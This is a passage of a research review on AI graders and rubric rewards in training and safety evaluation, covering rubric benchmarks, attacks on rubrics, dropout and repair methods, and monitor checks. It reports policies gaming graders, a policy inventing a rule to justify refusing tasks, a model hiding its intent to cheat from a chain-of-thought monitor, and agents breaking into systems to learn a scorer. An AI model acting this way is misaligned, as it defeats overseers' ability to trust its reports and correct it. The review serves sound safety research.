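The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. If a typical token has a probability of 60 percent with the rubric and 40 percent without it, the gap is about −0.41. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 50 percent, the gap shrinks to about −0.18. The policy then writes more as it would with the rubric in its prompt, even when the rubric is absent.

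This works as a signal because answers written with the rubric in the prompt were already good before training. The panel gave the untrained model's medical answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak grader never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. A policy moves toward the answers written with the rubric if it learns to meet the criteria, but not if it learns the weak grader's mistakes.

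In all four training runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate that point. For the three sizes of policy trained on medical questions with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100. Stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points, which is more but still a fairly small loss on this measure.

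The gap can't show what a rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Measuring the gap also requires criteria that exist before the answer, so it doesn't work for a grader such as DeepSeek-GRM, which has no fixed list to put in the policy's prompt.

### When the grader writes the criteria

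A grader that writes its own criteria could in principle add a warning against false claims where a fixed rubric lacks one. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how good such criteria are. They collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing datasets, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Each grader then judged the pairs with no criteria, with criteria it wrote from the question alone, and with the experts' criteria. The table gives verdict accuracy in percent.

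| Grader | No criteria | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Self-written criteria helped every grader, but human-written criteria added another 22 to 28 points. Stronger graders gained almost as much from the human-written criteria as weaker ones did, so graders' ability to apply criteria seems to have improved faster than their ability to choose them.

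More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0 percent with four sampled sets of criteria and 46.8 percent with 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 percent, and letting it revise its criteria changed its accuracy by less than a point. It reached 75.4 percent when given only two of the experts' criteria, picked at random. Extra sampling did help DeepSeek-GRM, but it can't supply a criterion that the model almost never generates.

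One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria were about the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed. The grader therefore chose an answer that made up a 3 percent rate over one that asked for the rate.

The graders also did badly on about 80 safety questions. Their accuracy was 25 to 39 percent with model-written criteria, across the methods tested, and 89 to 95 percent with human-written criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that the models rarely specified when an answer should refuse the request. Across all subjects, five methods of generating criteria recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the experts' criteria. More than half of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the experts' lists, though some of these may still be sensible.

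The grader still made mistakes when applying criteria written by humans. In one case, the experts required complete code that the user could paste in. The grader noted that an answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers looked for pairs that mislead graders. But the hard pairs are still relevant to training, because reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward answers that fool the grader.

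### Criteria learned from past mistakes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor criteria because they describe a good answer in general, with words such as "clear" and "complete", when the task is to tell two similar answers apart. Their system, SVR, learns a bank of about 1,000 criteria from 36,591 pairs in HelpSteer3:

1. A language model reads a preferred and a rejected answer and proposes criteria that separate them.
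2. The system learns a weight for each criterion and learns which criteria suit which questions.
3. It finds the pairs that it still gets wrong or only barely right, and has a model write new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred ones.
4. These hard cases produce further criteria, and the system removes duplicates and criteria that rarely help.

After three rounds, the bank is fixed. For a new question, the system picks six criteria from the question alone, as ReVeR does, and adds up the comparisons:

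margin = sum over the chosen criteria of (relevance to the question × weight × result of the comparison)

With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, SVR reached 82.8 percent on RubricBench, compared with 59.0 percent when the grader wrote its own criteria and 83.1 percent when it used human-written ones. The bank also worked with four other graders without retraining.

The wording of the criteria explains only part of this. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3 percent, about five points above the accuracy with self-written criteria. Much of what the system learned from human preference data was evidently how much each criterion matters. The bank may also have had an advantage on RubricBench because the benchmark takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed questions with overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect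 those annotators' preferences. On three other, more ordinary benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the same grader without criteria.

Their tests also cast some doubt on the benefit of self-written criteria. Across five graders, accuracy on RubricBench averaged 57.3 percent with self-written criteria and 57.4 percent without any. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1 percent without criteria in these tests and 40.2 percent in the original study, so the baseline depends on the prompt. Human criteria have a large advantage in both papers.

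SVR can still leave out important criteria. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, SVR ranked a bulleted list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because none of its criteria checked whether the answer did the task. It also scored almost nine points lower than human criteria on safety. A policy could learn to exploit such omissions, as the science policy in an earlier experiment learned to write outlines in place of answers. Sun and colleagues did not use SVR as a reward in reinforcement learning.

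### Criteria under attack

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests generated criteria against answers written to exploit them. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion they can't support. An honest answer has to point this out. A separate document, the certificate, lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to score both that answer and a prepared honest answer, and Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

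One task was to give a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents allow no estimate, scored 36.

Attacks succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubric. Opus 5 had the lowest rate and GPT-5.4-mini the highest. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the rates were 36 to 98 percent. Rubrics based on the certificates had no failures on those 45 tasks, but that result is partly built in, because the same certificates also defined what counted as a violation.

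Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the difficult tasks, the success rate fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was clearly larger than chance would explain, and that is before any correction for testing three models. The absolute rates are also uncertain because they depend on which model checks the certificates. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the success rate was 33, 67 or 76 percent depending on the checking model.

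The attacker could read the rubric, which gave it an advantage over a policy in training. The policy has to find weaknesses through rewards, but it gets many more attempts.

### Whether changing criteria protect the reward

A grader that writes new criteria for each grading can judge a policy by different criteria each time. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks. On 27 of those tasks, the attacker beat at least one rubric but failed to beat at least one other.

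Reinforcement learning responds to the average reward. Suppose an unsupported claim scores 1.0 when the criteria have a loophole and 0.2 when they do not, while an honest answer always scores 0.6. The claim scores higher on average if more than half of the sets of criteria have the loophole. Opus 4.8's rubrics failed in 63 percent of draws on the difficult tasks. At that rate the claim would average about 0.70, and training would favor it even though it often scores below the honest answer.

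New criteria therefore protect the reward only if loopholes are rare or differ from set to set. The sampling results in RubricBench suggest otherwise. If 32 sets of criteria are no better than four, the model is probably repeating the same omissions in different words.

Self-written criteria are also much harder to check. In the Scale AI experiment, a person could in principle have reviewed all 12,519 medical rubrics before training. With 16 answers per question and five passes through the data, a grader that wrote new criteria for every answer would have produced about a million sets, and people would have read a small sample at most. None of these studies compared a policy trained against fixed criteria with one trained against self-written criteria, so there is no direct measurement of which kind is easier to game.

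### Hiding part of the rubric

Debate and a small share of true answers give the grader more information about an answer. Two newer remedies change the criteria instead. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, borrow an idea from neural networks, where switching off random units during training keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. At each training step, they remove a random share of a rubric's criteria, keep at least three, and calculate the reward from the rest:

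reward = (weights of kept criteria met) / (weights of kept criteria)

All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same kept criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to count as "well organized", is now rewarded only when that criterion is kept.

Yang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. On average, dropout only rescales an answer's lead over its group, and GRPO cancels the rescaling. But it also adds noise to the lead, with a variance of

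f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions of the criteria)

where f is the chance of dropping a criterion. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points and f is one half. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4. If four criteria contribute a point each, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Training gets a clearer signal from the answer that is better in several ways. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

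Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference grader. The test questions came from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, which have their own rubrics. The table gives the average reference score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
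| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The share of criteria that the training grader credited but the reference grader rejected also fell, from 37.3 to 29.5 percent for the largest policy on science questions. When about 60 percent of the criteria were removed, the medical score fell slightly below the score without dropout.

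Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest policy's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from dropout. Each condition had only one training run.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates, because a trick still raises the score if either copy remains. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both copies are dropped only 25 percent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so both are gone half of the time. It improved the reference scores further in both fields and at every size.

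Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric left out. In the burn example, the long answer meets all four criteria, so it still scores 1.0 when any one of them is dropped. The short answer always scores lower, between 0.6 and 0.89. Dropout makes the grader's mistakes and the rubric's easy points less reliable sources of reward, but the long answer still loses no points for the butter.

### Repairing criteria before training

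Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions before training starts. A language model writes a first rubric from the question, and their system, RubricArmor, then runs up to seven rounds of attack and repair:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious flaw.
2. The grader scores the answer. If it earns full marks, another model checks that the flaw is real and substantially lowers the quality.
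3. A repairing model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewing model checks that the other valid criteria are still in place.

For example, if the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the first rubric only requires the answer to name Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about location.

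With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, average accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs rose from 70.1 percent with the first drafts to 77.1 percent with the revised versions. The best competing method reached 74.0 percent. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out bad answers, because accuracy was only 71.7 percent when it just described possible flaws. The gain did not come from longer rubrics, which grew only from an average of 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark. On the same benchmark, GLM-5.1, a stronger rubric writer, improved less, from 85.4 to 86.3 percent.

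The team then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 15.6 percent before training, 18.2 percent with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3 percent with repaired ones. The repairs added little for the strongest policy, whose win rate was 41.7 percent with unrepaired rubrics and 42.4 percent with repaired ones.

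A repair also covers only the flaws that the attacking model finds. A rubric that now checks the continent can still miss a false date for the founding of Paris. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover every such error, but it is harder to apply than a specific one because the grader has to check each claim itself, and the grader may wrongly mark the criterion as met.

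The evidence that RubricArmor reduces gaming is indirect. The RubricArmor team reports that the gains remained after adjusting for length and formatting, two common ways to inflate a score. But GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, and in the Meta and Yale experiment that model preferred a policy that had learned to refuse its tasks. The team did not compare the training reward with a reference grader's score during training, so it is unknown whether repaired criteria delay when the two diverge.

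## AI graders in safety evaluation

Developers use AI graders in safety work, as in training, because there is more text than people can read. A training grader that overlooks a false statement makes a model somewhat worse, but a grader that overlooks unsafe behavior in a safety test can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Safety rules and automated audits

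In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the company's written safety rules and trained them to reason about the rules before answering. During reinforcement learning, a language model with the rules in its prompt scored the answers. Liu and colleagues cite this as a successful use of reasoning models as graders, although the models in their own study learned to invent a rule to justify refusing. People wrote OpenAI's rules, but a rule against helping with serious harm does not define "serious" or "help". The grader has to decide what counts as each for every request, so it still sets part of the standard.

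Graders also rate whole conversations. In an automated audit, one language model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a grader rates the transcript for behavior such as deception or flattery. Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source tool that works this way, in December 2025. An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps and contain only one unsafe action, so checking the grader's rating takes much longer than for a short answer.

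Anthropic's researchers compared Bloom's ratings of 40 transcripts with their own. Of the 11 graders they tried, Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true value for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Both graders date from 2025, and newer models may write transcripts that are harder to rate.

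A rank correlation also doesn't show what share of unsafe transcripts a grader catches. Simple agreement doesn't show this either when unsafe behavior is rare. If 2 percent of transcripts are unsafe, a grader that passes everything agrees with the human labels 98 percent of the time.

### Rating a laboratory's own research

Anthropic also uses its models to rate its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three public measurements, including the share of AI research that AI performs. The resulting index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

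Claude reached level 4 in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The assessment used internal records such as Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that researchers sampled 20 percent of activity each week in July and that an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. A Claude model therefore rated how much other Claude models had contributed. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

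The line between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgment, and small errors in drawing it can change the result noticeably. More than 90 percent of the work was rated level 3 or above, including about 65 percent at level 3. If the rater wrongly moved one in ten level 3 tasks up to level 4, the true share at level 4 would be about 19 percent instead of 26. A constant error would affect the level of the index more than its rise since February. A change in the rater, or in how employees describe their work in Slack, could also distort the rise.

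Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff on a related question. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If so, part of the measured progress reflects which tasks are easy to grade.

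According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but disagreed about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

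### A lower rate with the same behavior

A safety evaluation often reports the share of transcripts that a grader flags. That share depends on how the model behaves and on how much the grader catches, and training can change both.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe. The grader catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. After further training, the model behaves unsafely just as often, but in ways that the grader catches only half as often. The last column shows what happens if unsafe behavior also doubles.

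| | Before training | After, same behavior | After, worse behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Safe but flagged | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Reported rate (%) | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Verdict accuracy (%) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 96.8 |

The reported rate falls by a third even though behavior has not changed, and it stays at 2.8 percent when unsafe behavior doubles. Verdict accuracy barely changes, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would see little cause for concern.

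An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Before training, this gives (2.78 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 2.0 percent, which is right. After training, the catch rate is 45 percent, but an evaluator who still uses 90 percent gets (1.88 − 1) / 89, or about 1.0 percent. The correction then makes the error worse, because it suggests unsafe behavior has halved. Using 45 percent gives the right answer, but the evaluator has to measure that rate on the trained model's transcripts.

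### The same grader in training and testing

The example doesn't explain why the grader became less effective, but there is reason to expect this if the grader also supplied the training reward. Suppose a grader recognises blunt dangerous medical advice but misses it when the answer ends by recommending a doctor. Training could then teach the model to add that recommendation while still giving dangerous advice, and the grader would miss more of it.

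1. During training, blunt dangerous answers lose reward. Dangerous answers that recommend a doctor earn as much as safe ones.
2. Training makes blunt dangerous answers rare. Some give way to safe answers and others to dangerous answers with the recommendation added.
3. In the evaluation, the same grader misses the same kind of answer.
4. The evaluation therefore counts both changes as improvements, though only the first is one.

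Suppose 18 of the 20 unsafe transcripts are blunt and 2 recommend a doctor. Training turns 9 of the blunt ones into safe answers and adds the recommendation to the other 9. The model has improved, from 20 unsafe transcripts to 11, but the grader flags none of the 11, which all recommend a doctor. It reports a rate of 1.0 percent, made up entirely of false alarms. An evaluator who subtracted the known false-flag rate would conclude that the problem had disappeared.

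A second grader helps only if it catches unsafe transcripts that the first one misses. If each grader misses half of them and their misses are unrelated, only a quarter get past both, but if they miss the same ones, half still do. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so their mistakes probably overlap more than those of unrelated models. Even an unrelated grader is not guaranteed to catch what the first one misses, since Liu and colleagues' refusing policy also scored highly with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

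Keeping a separate grader for evaluation also gives less protection if developers act on its results. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the grader flags least is doing best-of-n sampling on whole models instead of answers. Choosing among ten versions applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but it still favors a version whose faults the grader misses.

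A safety evaluation can reasonably include the training grader as one of several. Its scores show whether the model learned what training rewarded, and a new grader's scores may differ only because it interprets the rules differently. But the training grader's verdict is not independent evidence that the model is safe.

### Confidence from a readable rationale

A sensible rationale makes a grader's verdict easier to believe, but it should raise a reader's confidence less if wrong verdicts often come with equally sensible rationales.

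Suppose a grader's verdicts are right 90 percent of the time. Its rationale is convincing for 90 percent of the right verdicts and 80 percent of the wrong ones. Among verdicts with convincing rationales, the share that are right is

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.91

The rationale has raised the probability that the verdict is right by one percentage point. A reader who assumes that only 20 percent of wrong verdicts come with convincing rationales would put that probability at almost 98 percent. The reader becomes much more confident, although the grader's accuracy has not changed.

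If training a grader to write better reasons makes every rationale convincing, a convincing rationale no longer helps anyone tell right verdicts from wrong ones. However, in several experiments that rewarded reasons, the graders' verdicts also became more accurate, which would justify some additional trust.

A rationale lets people find errors that they couldn't see from a score alone. In the college-advice example, a reader could see that Rubric-ARM's count of the letter p changed with the order of the answers. When another team required a grader to quote the text that satisfied each criterion, missing content became easy to spot. A flag that quotes the agent's unsafe command can save an auditor from searching hundreds of steps for it. In each case, the useful part of the rationale is a claim the reader can check against the transcript.

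This helps much more with flags than with passes. An auditor can check "the agent deleted the log at step 212" by going to that step, but might have to read the whole transcript to check "the agent behaved honestly throughout". Yet the dangerous errors in the medical example are all passes. An evaluator could ask the grader to quote the most suspicious passage in every transcript it passes, which would at least give a human reviewer somewhere to start.

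### Attention to the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider the figures robust.

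Neither case involved a grader that states its own criteria, so neither is evidence that such graders are especially easy to game. The Hugging Face case suggests that capable agents may look for a scoring rule they haven't been given. A developer who relies on keeping the grader's criteria hidden should therefore test whether the agent can access or infer them. The time-horizon case shows that an evaluator has to decide what counts as cheating before reporting a score, and a grader that writes its own criteria may decide this differently in each run.

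### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the risks of a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. During training, OpenAI hides the policy's chain of thought from the automated graders that supply the reward. Guan and colleagues did the same in 2024.

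Suppose a coding agent plans to skip a required test and claim that it passed. If the grader reads the plan, the agent loses reward. Training can teach the agent to avoid that loss by running the test or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning, and leaving out a sentence may be easier to learn than fixing the program. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI strongly penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to conceal the intention and kept cheating.

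A grader that sees only the result, and not the policy's reasoning, can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one and may miss a problem that is explicit in the hidden reasoning. OpenAI accepts this limitation in training so that the reasoning remains useful to a separate monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. The company measures it during training and again before deployment.

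The separation can't remove every influence of training on reasoning, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control its chain of thought. It also found that models reason better without writing the steps down when they have stronger base models or certain changes in architecture. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

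In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9 percent of tests where the reasoning ran 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These tests measured whether a model could alter its reasoning when told to, so they do not show that Astra usually does so on its own.

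In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many higher-severity misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, it could also have caught a smaller share of Astra's misalignment, which would explain some of the drop. Human labels on a sample of the unflagged tasks could separate these explanations, which a count of flags alone can't do.

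R-Align and RM-NLHF reward a grader's reasons, whereas OpenAI avoids rewarding a policy's chain of thought. Rewarding reasons makes sense if the aim is a critique that describes an answer well, but it makes the critique less reliable for an auditor who wants evidence of why the grader gave its score, because the grader has learned to write what the checker accepts. A developer could reward a separate critique and leave the grader's earlier reasoning unrewarded, so that an auditor could compare the two.

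### Checks on passes and flags

The most direct check is to have people label transcripts from the trained model, including some that the grader passed. In the first invented example, the grader flags 19 of 1,000 transcripts after training, and 11 of the 981 it passes are unsafe. People who read only the flagged transcripts would find 9 unsafe ones and 10 false alarms, but would miss the 11 unsafe ones that the grader passed.

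Reading 100 random passes leaves about a 30 percent chance of finding no unsafe transcripts. Reading 300 lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If reviewers find 3 unsafe transcripts among the 300, the estimate for all 981 passes is about 10 missed cases, which means the grader catches roughly 9 out of 19, or 47 percent. This estimate is rough, because the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 25. But even if the grader missed only 3, it caught 9 of 12, or 75 percent, well below the old figure of 90 percent.

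Human review takes much more work when failures are rare. Mint reports that Anthropic's internal monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one to two per 1,000 transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The published figures cover what the monitors flagged and include no estimate of what they missed. If one in 10,000 unflagged transcripts were unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unsafe transcript.

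At that scale, a second grader from another model family can check the passes, and people can review those on which the two graders disagree. The reference panels in the Scale AI experiments similarly used models from three companies. People still need to read a small random sample of passes, because comparing the graders won't reveal failures that both miss.

Evaluators can also insert transcripts with known faults. This is a quick way to measure how often the grader catches faults, but it covers only those the evaluators thought of. A grader may catch every planted lie and still miss subtler lies that survived training. Labels on the trained model's own output take longer to collect, but they cover the behavior the evaluation is supposed to measure.

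Reversing a criterion tests whether the grader follows it. In the experiment by Bagaria and colleagues, most verdicts did not change as expected. To test a safety rule this way, an evaluator would choose transcripts that clearly satisfy one version of the rule and violate the other, so that a grader following the rule would have to change its verdict. When the grader states its own criteria, the evaluator has to save them from one run, reverse one and supply the edited list in a second run, because otherwise the grader writes a new list.

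### Testing a reusable rubric

A company's published rules for its models apply to every conversation, so a badly worded rule can spoil many evaluations at once. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, May 2026), by a team from Amazon, describes a way to test such reusable rubrics. It treats a rubric and the grader that applies it as a single measuring instrument. A grader using a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

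The researchers test four properties:

- Structure: each criterion should cover one behavior and state concretely what earns a high or low score.
- Reliability: different graders should agree, and a grader's scores should survive repetition and rewording.
- Preference fit: scores should help predict which answers people prefer.
- Resistance to gaming: an answer that violates the purpose of a criterion should not score highly on it.

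For the last property, one model reads a criterion and writes an answer that should score highly while defeating its purpose. The grader scores the answer. A third model, which knows neither the strategy nor the score, decides whether the answer is a genuine violation. The result is

fool rate = (attempts that score highly and are confirmed violations) / (all attempts)

Roy and colleagues applied these tests to six methods of producing rubrics, using four datasets of human preferences. AgentEval's rubrics produced the highest agreement between graders, 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Auto-Rubric's rubrics had the lowest fool rate, 30 percent. Agreement between graders alone therefore does not show that a rubric is hard to game, because the graders may all misread a criterion in the same way.

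The tests also guide repairs. One removes criteria that distinguish answers without matching human preferences. Length, for example, differs in many pairs, but people may prefer the longer answer only about half the time. Removing such criteria raised verdict accuracy from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. A second repair rewrites criteria to specify what should not earn credit, to cap the score when something essential is missing, or to replace an abstract quality with something observable. The system keeps a rewrite only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement between graders too much. The fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, while agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519.

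More than a third of the attempts still succeeded after the repair. The model that confirms violations can also be wrong, so its decisions need checking against human labels. The accuracy figures come from general preference data, where the worse answer is often merely less helpful. To use the method for a safety rubric, a developer would need labelled examples of the violations the rubric is meant to catch, preferably from the model the developer is about to release.
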